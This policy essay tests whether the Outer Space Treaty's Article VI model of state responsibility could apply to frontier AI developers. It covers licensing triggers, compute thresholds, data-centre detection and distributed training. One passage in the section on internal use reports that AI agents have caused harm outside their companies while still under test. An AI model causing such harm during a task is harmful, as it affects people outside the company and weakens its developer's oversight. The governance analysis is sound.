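# Where the space-law precedent fails for frontier AI developers

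## How space law makes states answer for private companies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic law for activities in space. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unanimously in December 1966. By December 2025, 116 countries had ratified it and another 22 had signed it, according to the Orange County Bar Association's *Space Law 101* (2025). Its best-known provisions bar states from claiming territory in space and from putting nuclear weapons there. Under Article VI, a state that joins the treaty answers to other states for what its private firms do in space, and it must authorise and keep supervising those firms (the Article VI duty).

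Some writers want a similar rule for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the simplest version, each developer's home state, meaning the state where it is incorporated or has its main operations, would answer for it much as the United States answers for SpaceX. The rule is attractive because a government can currently treat an AI company's conduct abroad as the company's own affair. Whether the rule would work for AI depends on how it works in space, which is easiest to understand by starting with the general law it displaces.

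### The ordinary rule

International law normally treats a company's conduct as separate from its state's. The standard statement of the rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of ministries, soldiers and courts always counts. Private conduct counts only if it has a specific link to the government. Robison's *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* describes the links that matter for companies. Under Article 8, conduct is the state's if the private person was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it becomes the state's if the government later acknowledges and adopts it. The usual example is the seizure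 of the US embassy in Tehran by students. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible in 1980 because its government had endorsed the siege and kept it going.

A company's nationality does not make its acts those of the state, even if the company has its headquarters and staff there and pays its taxes there. The state does owe other states due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from harming them. It breaches that duty when its officials fail to act. So a state with a competent regulator and sensible precautions has a good defence even after a very bad accident, and a victim state bringing a complaint may have to show what the other government knew and neglected to do.

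These are default rules. Article 55 of the same text lets states agree on different rules for a particular subject, and most space lawyers regard Article VI as such an agreement. McDonald (2025), in *Democracy's Final Frontier*, a master's thesis at McGill University, accepts that view after testing it against the wording, context and drafting history of Article VI.

### Article VI and its neighbours

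The first sentence of Article VI places two obligations on states, joined by "and". States bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them on, and they bear responsibility for assuring that national activities conform to the treaty. Many treaties oblige states to ensure that private persons comply, and lawyers normally treat such clauses as duties of due diligence. Bin Cheng, whose reading most of the field follows, argued that responsibility for national activities must add something to this duty, because the promise to assure conformity would have been enough if states had meant to promise only diligence. On this reading, when a private operator breaks a rule of the treaty, the state has broken it too, however careful its regulators were. Cheng called this result "almost revolutionary" (Stotler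 2025, *Interpretation as Creation*).

Under the second sentence, private activities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Dembling and Arons (1967), writing as NASA lawyers just after the negotiations, took this in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* to prohibit strictly private, unregulated spaceflight, even if private flight became commonplace. They thought a state must at least license its operators and enforce some rules on them. Because supervision must be "continuing", the state's duty does not end when it grants a licence. The drafters never defined "appropriate", so where several states have ties to one operator, it is unclear whether all of them must license it or only one. In practice, every state that has legislated on private space activities has considered itself the appropriate one, as von der Dunk (2011) observes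 in *The Origins of Authorisation*.

Under the third sentence, when an international organisation operates in space, both the organisation and its members that have joined the treaty are responsible.

Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or supplies the territory or facility for it. Lawyers call any such state a launching state. One satellite may have several launching states, and none of them can give up that status. As von der Dunk puts it, "once a launching state, always a launching state". The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the rules in more detail. Under Article VIII, the state on whose register a space object appears, called the state of registry, keeps jurisdiction and control over the object and any crew while it is in space.

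The three articles can apply to different states. Suppose a company in country A launches a satellite from its own territory and then sells it, already in orbit, to a company in country B. B is then responsible under Article VI for what the satellite does. A remains liable under Article VII if the satellite hits something, although it has no authority over the new operator. Anyone drafting AI rules on "the space model" has to specify which of these relations should carry over.

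### How the clause arose

The rule came out of an argument about whether private companies should be allowed to operate in space. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to limit space activity to states. The United States wanted to allow private enterprise, though it had little at the time. Its main example, the Communications Satellite Corporation, was a federally regulated monopoly created under a federal statute.

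In 1963 Soviet delegates indicated that they could consider leaving room for private companies, provided that the state concerned controlled them and bore international responsibility for them. Von der Dunk sums up this compromise as "private activity but public responsibility". That December the General Assembly wrote it into its Declaration of Legal Principles, a non-binding resolution whose fifth paragraph contains nearly all of what became Article VI.

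When the treaty negotiators met in Geneva in July 1966, they had a Soviet draft and an American one. The Soviet draft repeated the paragraph from the Declaration, and the American draft had no comparable provision. According to Dembling and Arons, the US delegate "readily acceded" to the Soviet text and asked only to change "nongovernmental bodies corporate" to "nongovernmental entities", because "corporate" did not describe the bodies well enough. The Soviet delegate agreed, which ended debate on the first two sentences. Delegates argued more over international organisations. Article VII also came almost verbatim from the Soviet draft, and the American draft again had no equivalent. The US Senate later approved the whole treaty by 88 votes to none.

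Two Soviet jurists, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, later explained the Soviet reasoning. *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), an essay by the space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson on Völkerrechtsblog, quotes them at length. They considered it a state's internal affair whether to let private firms into space, but wanted relations in space to run between states, not between states and "private businessmen". Stotler notes the irony that, if Cheng reads the clause correctly, the Soviet Union turned every private American space venture into a government one for purposes of international responsibility, without any change to the American constitution.

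The Americans could easily accept the clause because hardly anyone outside governments could reach orbit, so it burdened an industry that did not yet exist. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, von der Dunk adds that the negotiators probably assumed public agencies would always know more about the technology than any firm they licensed, and he doubts that this still holds. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, already exist, sell abroad and can lobby. A government that accepted the same clause for them would know quite well whose conduct it was taking responsibility for, so the easy agreement of 1966 is a poor guide to how a negotiation over AI would go.

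### Two readings of "national activities"

How far the first sentence reaches depends on the words "national activities", which the treaty does not define. The traditional reading, which has several versions, is that they cover private activities over which the state has some legal hold. Some scholars take "national" to refer to a state's nationals, including companies. Others equate national activities with those for which the state is a launching state, but this fails when a satellite is sold in orbit, because the buyer's state may not be a launching state. Von der Dunk finds most support for a version based on jurisdiction, in which a state answers for whatever it can lawfully control through territory, nationality or registration, because responsibility should follow the legal power to control. States seem to agree. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which few of them have joined, refers to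 private entities "under their jurisdiction", a General Assembly resolution of 2013 is similarly broad, and New Zealand requires a permit even for certain launches and payloads overseas.

The main dissenter is Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat. In a 2010 monograph he applied the standard rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to Article VI step by step, and complained that other writers rarely named any method. He concludes that "national activities" means "activities of the nation", because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation", where "national" refers to what states do, and the drafters of Article IX wrote "nationals" when they meant private persons. He also thinks a short treaty of principles is unlikely to depart so sharply from general law, and notes that the negotiators barely discussed the sentence containing the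 phrase. On his reading, private conduct becomes a national activity only when the ordinary rules attribute it to the state. Steven Bartz has since argued that, because "national" appears only in the first sentence of Article VI, the state's duties for purely private activity are the procedural ones in the second sentence, to authorise and supervise it.

Stotler considers both readings defensible, with Schmeichel's closer to the text of the Vienna Convention and Cheng's closer to what states do. Schmeichel's history is also less complete than it looks, because he leaves aside the earlier dispute between the superpowers, which best explains why anyone wanted the clause.

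If Schmeichel and Bartz are right, the duty to assure conformity with the treaty may not apply to purely private missions, and commercial providers now account for about 70 per cent of launches. Nelson, on Völkerrechtsblog, nevertheless expects the two readings to give similar results. He argues that a state cannot lawfully license a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and that if the state fails to notice a violation, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. Licensing and supervising may also themselves create the link to government that the ordinary rule requires. In his example, an arms manufacturer tests weapons on the Moon. Its state either approved the test or failed to notice it, and may well be responsible either way.

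That is persuasive for gross violations, but less so where a state licenses properly and supervises competently, and the company still breaks a rule in a way that no reasonable inspector would have caught. On Cheng's reading the state is in breach, while on Schmeichel's it has done its duty, which is close to ordinary due diligence plus a compulsory licence. This may be the case that matters most for AI, since a capable regulator could easily miss something inside a model or the company that trains it. An AI treaty that copies the words of Article VI would also copy this disagreement, so its drafters would do better to write down which of the two rules the parties want.

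Cheng's version has drawbacks of its own. The law professor M. J. Durkee points out that if private conduct counts as the state's, then what a company openly does while its government stays silent may count as state practice, from which customary law develops. McDonald objects that this lets companies shape rules that do not bind them directly. A state that answers for everything its companies do may also prefer to let them do less. Stotler reports a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, linked slow progress on licensing new kinds of space activity to worries about authorisation, supervision and possible responsibility. Limiting companies in this way would appeal to some advocates of an AI rule, but not to governments that want their AI companies to win.

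### One satellite and its permissions

The duty is easier to judge in a concrete case, such as when a company in one country launches its communications satellite on a private rocket from another.

An operator's state must first authorise the planned operation under Article VI. National space laws use various names for this (licence, permit, approval), and von der Dunk writes that all these laws include conditions on the safe use of technology. Nearly all also make operators promise to reimburse the government, because a launching state has to pay other states for damage regardless of which company caused it. The United States also requires insurance, up to certain limits.

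The rocket needs a launch licence from the country it leaves. That country permanently becomes a launching state, even if both companies are foreign, so it has a strong motive to refuse permission or attach conditions. It can, for instance, require the launch contract to make the satellite's owner cover any later claim. Export controls also apply if launch hardware or sensitive components cross a border on the way to the pad. American export law treats launch systems and their parts as munitions.

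A satellite also needs radio frequencies to operate, and a company cannot obtain internationally protected frequencies for itself. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), an intergovernmental organisation to which almost every state belongs, manages the system. Every four years its members meet and allocate bands of the spectrum, at present between 8.3 kHz and 275 GHz, to categories of service. A state then requests particular frequencies for a planned service, and other states with earlier rights can object if they expect harmful interference. The states then coordinate until they reach a set of frequencies that raises no valid objection. Finally, the requesting state assigns those frequencies to the company, in effect granting it a domestic radio licence, and the ITU records the assignment in its Master International Frequency Register, which protects it from interference by others.

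Under the Registration Convention of 1975, the launching state must also enter the satellite on a national register and inform the UN Secretary-General. If there is more than one launching state, they decide among themselves which of them will register it. Robison worries that owners could shop around for a lax or bankrupt state. Von der Dunk advises the launch country in a case like this to consider insisting that it be the one to register the satellite. Once the satellite separates from the rocket and a ground station abroad takes over, the launch country no longer has control over the operator but is still liable, and registration at least gives it back some jurisdiction.

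In the years that follow, a state's practical control over an uncrewed satellite comes from its power to give orders to the people who operate it from a control room on its territory. Von der Dunk considers this ordinary territorial power much more effective, for uncrewed craft, than the special jurisdiction that comes with registration.

State oversight of private space companies has gaps. The consortium Sea Launch launched rockets from the high seas, where no state has territory, and companies have occasionally launched without their home state's permission. Still, an ordinary commercial operator deals with several governments before its satellite earns any money, and each has its own reason to scrutinize the operator.

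### The case for copying the rule

Someone who wants the same rule for frontier AI developers can argue that it makes governments easier to hold responsible. Under the ordinary rule, a state that suffers harm has to show that another government controlled the company or was careless. Under Article VI, on the traditional reading, it needs to show only that the company broke the rules and that the other state was responsible for licensing it. The other state can't excuse itself by saying that the firm was private. A government that knows it will answer for a company's conduct has a motive to license, inspect and demand insurance before anything goes wrong, and legislatures have responded. Robison cites a 2016 count of at least 26 states that regulate space activities, which is a minority of the treaty's parties, though presumably many of the others have no private operators to regulate. The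 rule also needs no world agency, because each state designs its own regulator, and two hostile superpowers were able to agree on it.

Verity Harding, who led global policy at the AI company DeepMind before turning to research at Cambridge, makes the political part of this case in *Lessons from history* (2020). She argues that global agreement on AI is possible because states concluded the Outer Space Treaty in a world at least as dangerous as today's, and that the treaty succeeded partly because it attempted so little. Her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, which TIME described before its publication, presents the treaty as a precedent for governing a new technology, alongside the regulation of embryo research and the early internet. Harding does not propose to copy Article VI. She lists private companies among the treaty's blind spots, saying it does not account for the abilities of firms such as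 SpaceX. That goes too far, since NASA's lawyers were already applying Article VI's second sentence to a private satellite company in 1967, but she is right that the drafters did not expect companies to do most of the flying.

In the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore proposes a similar rule for cyberspace. States would be responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from within their borders, whether officials or private persons carried them out, so governments could no longer disown the ransomware gangs they tolerate. White believes this would remove any need for due diligence. Yet he also writes that the focus would be on whether the state had authorised, supervised or "made real efforts to prevent" the activity, and a test of real efforts is a due diligence test. He concedes that fault and causation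 are hard to prove even in space, and that the *Woomera Manual*, an expert study of the law on military space operations, is more cautious than he is about private actors. His model may suit AI developers better than the hackers he designed it for, because a company with a head office and investors will probably apply for a licence and a ransomware gang will not.

The boldest claim that space law resembles frontier AI governance appears in a funding application on Manifund, a website for charitable grants. A lawyer who advises firms on the European Union's AI Act asks for $28,000 to fund the first three months of a year-long study of what AI governance can learn from commercial space law, which the application calls the one field "structurally isomorphic" to frontier AI. The applicant argues that in both fields, private actors deploy capabilities with possible global effects and no clear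 territorial jurisdiction, the people at risk have no say in the decisions, and states had to invent coordination from scratch. Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals differ, on this account, because they have clear national jurisdiction and harms that are easier to identify. The likeness is therefore a premise of the proposed research, not a finding.

Part of that premise is doubtful. No state owns outer space, but space companies' engineers, launch pads and control rooms are on some state's territory, and governments exert control through them. AI developers also have staff and data centres on national territory. Since both industries are within reach of the law, the comparison depends on what a government gains control of when it applies the law to them.

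### Five features the rule relies on

The Article VI duty covers a great deal of activity in space because of five features of spaceflight that the treaty's drafters could take for granted. An AI version of the duty needs each of these features or a substitute that does the same job. Even in the space industry, the rule is harder to apply when one is missing.

1. A rare and visible act triggers the duty. By Nelson's figures on Völkerrechtsblog, a rocket went up about every 28 hours in 2025, which makes a little over 300 launches a year worldwide, and a launch is very hard to hide. Regulators know when someone needs a licence, and other states can see when someone has gone without. The rule is less comfortable with activities that begin in orbit, such as repairing satellites or mining, which have no launch of their own. Those are among the activities on which licensing has lagged.

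2. There are few physical bottlenecks on the way. A company needs a rocket, a launch site and radio frequencies, and governments control access to all of them. Sea Launch showed what happens when one gives way: with no territory under the launch pad, the guarantee that some state would always be liable by reason of territory was gone.

3. The tie between object and state lasts. A launching state stays one, and an entry on a register gives a particular government authority over a particular object while it remains in space. A sale in orbit does not break the tie, but it can leave one state liable for a satellite that another state's company is flying.

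4. The operator keeps control. The satellite stays at the far end of a radio link, so a government that can give orders to the operator can, through the operator, change what the satellite does. Von der Dunk thinks this may not last. He leaves open whether "national activities" and "launching state" would still be adequate concepts if advanced AI, in place of people on the ground, decided what a spacecraft did.

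5. Harm leads back to an object. Damage in space law is damage by a space object, a piece of hardware that some state launched, and once investigators have identified the object they have a state to send the claim to. Fault can remain in dispute, above all after a collision in orbit, but an injured state seldom has to begin by asking what kind of thing hit it.

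## Choosing the activity that needs a licence

Anyone drafting an Article VI duty for AI must first decide which activity needs a licence. Space regulators seldom face this question, because almost everything a company does in orbit begins with a launch. Launches are rare and hard to hide. They are expensive and need cleared airspace, so many people outside the company know about them in advance. Each launch also happens at a known moment, which gives the government a last chance to refuse. A company that wants a second satellite in orbit needs another place on a rocket and has to ask permission again.

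An AI developer instead trains a model, uses it internally, sells access to it and sometimes publishes it, after which strangers adapt it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum that the legal research institute LawAI wrote while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, outlines a full American regime that would license the hardware, the creation of models and their dissemination. It concludes that existing statutes could not support all of this and that Congress would have to legislate.

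### From training to fine-tuning

Training sets a model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A licence for training therefore comes before there is anything to steal or misuse, and it is the closest match to a launch licence. But the regulator has to judge a plan, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Legislators have dealt with this by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, as a rough guide to a model's power. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26.

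A training run is also less of a single event than a launch. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, then move to post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. They can return to post-training months later or build a new model from an old one, so the rule has to specify which of these steps needs a new licence.

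Once a model exists, the developer's staff can use it the same day, for instance to write software. A licence for internal use would cover models that never go on sale. Such models matter because AI agents (AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code) have already caused harm outside the company while still under test. But internal use happens out of public view, so a regulator would depend on company logs, on-site inspectors or employees willing to talk. Internal use is also hard to define for licensing. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means running it, so a rule against running unlicensed models would also forbid the tests on which the licence ought to depend. The law would have to allow testing under restrictions and require a licence once the company gives the model real work.

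Selling access is the easiest activity to notice. The weights of most leading models stay on servers the developer controls, and users reach the models over the internet. The developer advertises the service, officials can sign up for it themselves, and refusing a licence costs the developer revenue. By the time sales begin, though, the developer may have been using the model for months, and a thief could already have taken the weights. The developer can also replace the model behind an unchanged product name, so a licence for the service has to specify how large a change requires a new one.

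Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. Publication resembles a launch because it happens in public, at one moment, and the developer cannot undo it. Permitting it by mistake would therefore do more harm than a mistaken permission at any other stage. But a licence for release alone would miss every model that a developer keeps to itself, and in the United States it would need new law. LawAI's memorandum explains that American export rules can treat posting non-public data on the internet as an export, but generally do not reach software that its owner has made available to everyone without restriction, so a developer that publishes openly tends to fall outside the rules.

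Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to specialise it or change its behaviour. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so requiring a licence for every fine-tune would overwhelm the regulator with applications for harmless changes. But if fine-tuning needed no licence, someone could turn a licensed model into something the regulator never considered. While compiling a list of models above the EU's threshold, the research organisation Epoch AI noted that discussions in Europe pointed towards excluding fine-tunes unless they significantly modify the risk. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a much stricter proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues to ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP.

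### What outsiders can see

AI is software, but the largest models are trained in data centers that an inspector could look at, just as one could look at a rocket. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. On current plans, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will pass 2,200 MW in 2028.

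Epoch AI finds these data centres through news reports and company announcements, then buys satellite pictures to measure them. According to its *Methodology*, a modern AI data centre can be recognised by a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch estimates the power inside from the number and size of the cooling fans, and checks the estimate against local permits for the diesel generators. At Abilene, six separate estimates of the power per building fell between 139 and 190 MW. Epoch thinks that about 80 per cent of its power estimates lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A government that could demand electricity records would get more accurate figures. It would also have time to act, since the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI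 data centers*.

However, a data centre is like the launch pad, but the licence is for the launch. Satellite pictures can show that a building exists, but not what its chips are computing. Epoch points out that one site may run many jobs for different customers, and that AI companies' deals to rent capacity are often secret. Its database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent interval 30 to 79 per cent), and sites below 100 MW are harder to find.

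The runs that current laws single out are also small relative to the capacity of the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts Microsoft's Atlanta site at about 3 × 10^20 useful training operations a second. At that rate the site would reach California's 10^26 FLOP in under four days, and the EU's 10^25 in a little over nine hours. A developer that spread 10^26 FLOP over a hundred days would need about 4 per cent of the site. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the share keeps shrinking. The very largest runs still need the largest data centres, but if the licence starts at a fixed number of FLOP, the regulator will have to rely on the company's declarations and on inspectors who can read its records.

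Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A single server or a small group of them is enough, although a service with hundreds of millions of users needs data centres, as training does. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, warns that many small deployments in different places may together use as much compute as one concentrated frontier deployment, while each remains too small to detect. Physical evidence can therefore help a regulator find the companies that train the largest models, but it will not reveal everyone who runs a copy.

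### Training split across sites

Detection would be harder if developers stopped training in one place, and to some extent they already have. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to train across several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). Separate clusters can be side by side, but researchers have also made it easier to train over long distances. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work through many batches on its own copy of the model before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes one such method, designed to keep a run going when hardware fails. It reports that groups of chips training independently, each at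 its own pace, produced models comparable with those from standard training at several sizes.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two kinds of developer that might use distributed training: large companies that link their own data centres, and communities that pool computers over the internet. The large companies would do it mostly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Each of the dozen sites would draw about as much power as Abilene and be just as visible. But the sites could lie in several countries, which would make the run hard to license because no country would host all of it.

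Pooled training over the internet would be harder to see, but it is far behind the frontier. In December 2025 the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, by Epoch's estimate. They were growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, and would take some five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch thinks bandwidth will not stop them, but doubts that the networks can recruit enough computers this decade. One of its comparisons is with folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, which at peak capacity could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, well short of the frontier but above the EU's threshold. More recently, Cruz claimed in *Orion-100B* the largest run of this kind so far, on a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The claim comes from the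 company behind the technology, the run was at an early stage, and a model's size does not tell us how much compute went into training it.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI. He simulates a wealthy developer that sets out to avoid the rules by using only sites too small for any registration rule so far proposed. The simulation suggests that the developer could pass the EU's compute threshold with about $31 million of hardware, and California's with about $3.8 billion. But by his own adjustment for quality, the run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than an ordinary run could with about a fifth as much compute, and the simulation extrapolates beyond the scale that anyone has tested. He recommends rewarding or protecting informants, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and registering clusters by their memory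 as well as their speed.

Much of the difference between Epoch and Rahman depends on who would be hiding the training run. Rahman calculates that, at ordinary internet speeds, a split run at the EU's threshold costs about three times as much as one in a single place. A company with investors, customers and a product to sell has little reason to pay that, so split training does little to weaken a rule aimed at frontier AI developers as they are now. It matters more if the threshold is low, or if the developer never intended to apply for a licence. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep scaling, frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

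### How compute thresholds go out of date

Legislators who set a compute threshold want to regulate what a model can do, and use FLOP as a stand-in because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares such stand-ins to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which is far easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some fast driving is safe. A rule based on a stand-in can fail to serve its purpose, as happened with the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". Soon afterwards it emerged that the Soviet Union planned a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a full circle, so it would not count as being in orbit. The superpowers did not agree on a ban that named such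 missiles until 1979.

The compute rules adopted so far require less than a launch licence does. As Rahman summarises them, the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for general-purpose models above its compute threshold. SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers above 10^26 FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. Biden's order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for runs mainly on biological sequence data. None of the three makes a developer wait for permission. The same thresholds would matter much more in a licensing rule, because they would determine which developers need permission.

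The thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years. If *r* is 3, it will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, just above the EU threshold. If *r* is 6, it will take about 2.8 × 10^24, and neither the European nor the Californian threshold would catch a new model as capable as one that both catch today.

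Nobody knows *r* precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year, citing a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho makes a best guess of about ten, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and adds that his answer might change from one day to the next. He is cautious because developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and most estimates leave out post-training. He also concedes that one of his own papers may have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine, as another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued.

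Other methods give very different results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier with less compute. It finds yearly reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates a reduction of about 60 times a year as a weighted average, or 16 as a median. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gains over about a decade at roughly 3,360 times, or about 2.2 times a year. It attributes most of this to a few design changes that help large runs much more than small ones. If that is right, the compute needed for a given capability may fall more slowly once it is already low. But the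 experiments used tiny models, and applying the result to real ones involves what Ho calls "heroically extrapolating".

| Yearly fall in compute | Where the rate comes from | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, two years later | Time until it takes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.9 years |
| 3 times | within the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
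| 6 times | top of the same range | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The last column matters most to a treaty drafter because, even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that now takes ten times the EU's training-compute threshold would fall below that threshold in less than three years. Negotiators could easily need that long to agree on a new number.

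A new model can need less training compute than the one it replaces, so a compute threshold can cover a model but not its successor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor, probably because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold and below California's. The exact figure is uncertain, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so GPT-5 doesn't show that training compute has stopped mattering.

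Meanwhile the same threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that licensed each of them individually would spend most of its time on models well behind the frontier.

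American export controls on supercomputers followed the same pattern in the 1990s. LawAI says that in 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding this threshold, so officials raised it repeatedly, including three times in 2000, until it reached 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, much as developers might now link small sites. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

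### Capability, company or chips

A drafter could avoid the stand-in and require a licence once a model shows a particular ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The EU AI Act already leaves room for this, since the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP as to one above it if it judges their capabilities equivalent. An ability trigger comes closest to the rule's purpose and does not become outdated as algorithms improve. But a developer can measure an ability only after training a model that has it, so the trigger cannot work for a licence to train. It works better for internal use, sale and release. Developers also control the tests, and a company that needs a licence only if its model shows the ability has a reason not to test thoroughly. Benchmarks can also overstate ability because, as Ho notes, developers can tune a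 model to score well without making it much better at real work. An outside evaluator would have to run the tests, with access to the model before anyone starts using it.

Licensing the company would solve some of these problems. One operating licence would cover training, internal use and sale, so the regulator would not have to decide exactly when a training run began. SB 53 works partly in this way, since its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. There are few candidates, and outsiders can roughly estimate their size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. A company would also stay covered if it became more efficient, whereas a rule based on FLOP might miss GPT-5.

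Revenue and total compute are also stand-ins, and they miss small firms. If Ho's best guess is right, in about two years a firm with a hundredth of today's frontier budget will be able to train a model as good as today's best. The drafter would also have to count affiliates together, or a large developer could do its riskiest work through a small subsidiary.

Chips come closest to space objects, since officials can count them, register them and stop them at a border. The United States already requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded to the first rule, in October 2022, by selling modified chips that fell outside it, and a year later the Commerce Department extended the rule to cover them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of any further redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Scher and colleagues would go further and register every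 cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But regulators would have far more chips to track than rockets. Epoch estimated that the world's AI compute in late 2025 was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, while launch regulators deal with a few hundred rockets a year. A chip register would also record only who could train a model, not whether anyone is doing so.

For frontier AI developers, the company licence seems the best starting point, with compute and revenue used only to decide who must apply. A registered company would then need approval before it used or released a model with abilities the regulator had listed. This is similar to a space company keeping a general relationship with its regulator and seeking a permit for each mission. Chip and data-centre registers would help to find firms that should have applied but did not. The thresholds would still need regular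 revision. LawAI suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can use it to interpret the threshold, and letting agencies change the threshold quickly. In a treaty, that probably means putting the figures in an annex that the parties can amend without ratifying the whole text again.

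## Choosing the state that must answer for the company

Article VI makes "the appropriate State Party" responsible for licensing a company but gives no test for identifying that state. Most space companies have their staff, control rooms and legal seat in one country, so the omission rarely matters. A large AI developer may have researchers in two countries, data centres in a third and investors in a fourth. If drafters of an AI treaty copied the phrase, governments could disagree over who should license such a company, or each could assume that another was doing it.

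### How space law picks a state

Space law links states to a private mission in different ways for different purposes. The state that licenses and supervises the mission usually has legal power over the operator through territory or nationality.

Liability for damage instead depends on the launch. Victims benefit when several states launch an object jointly, because the injured state may claim full compensation from any of them. The state that pays can then recover shares from the others.

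One government must control a space object, because two with equal authority could give it conflicting orders. That government is normally the state of registry, but the launching states may agree separately on jurisdiction and control, so a different state may give the orders.

The treaties give governments no procedure for agreeing on the appropriate state, so an operator with ties to two countries may need permission from both. Some national laws deal with this overlap. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986, for example, lets the government waive the licence requirement for an activity if it has arranged with another country to ensure that Britain's obligations are met.

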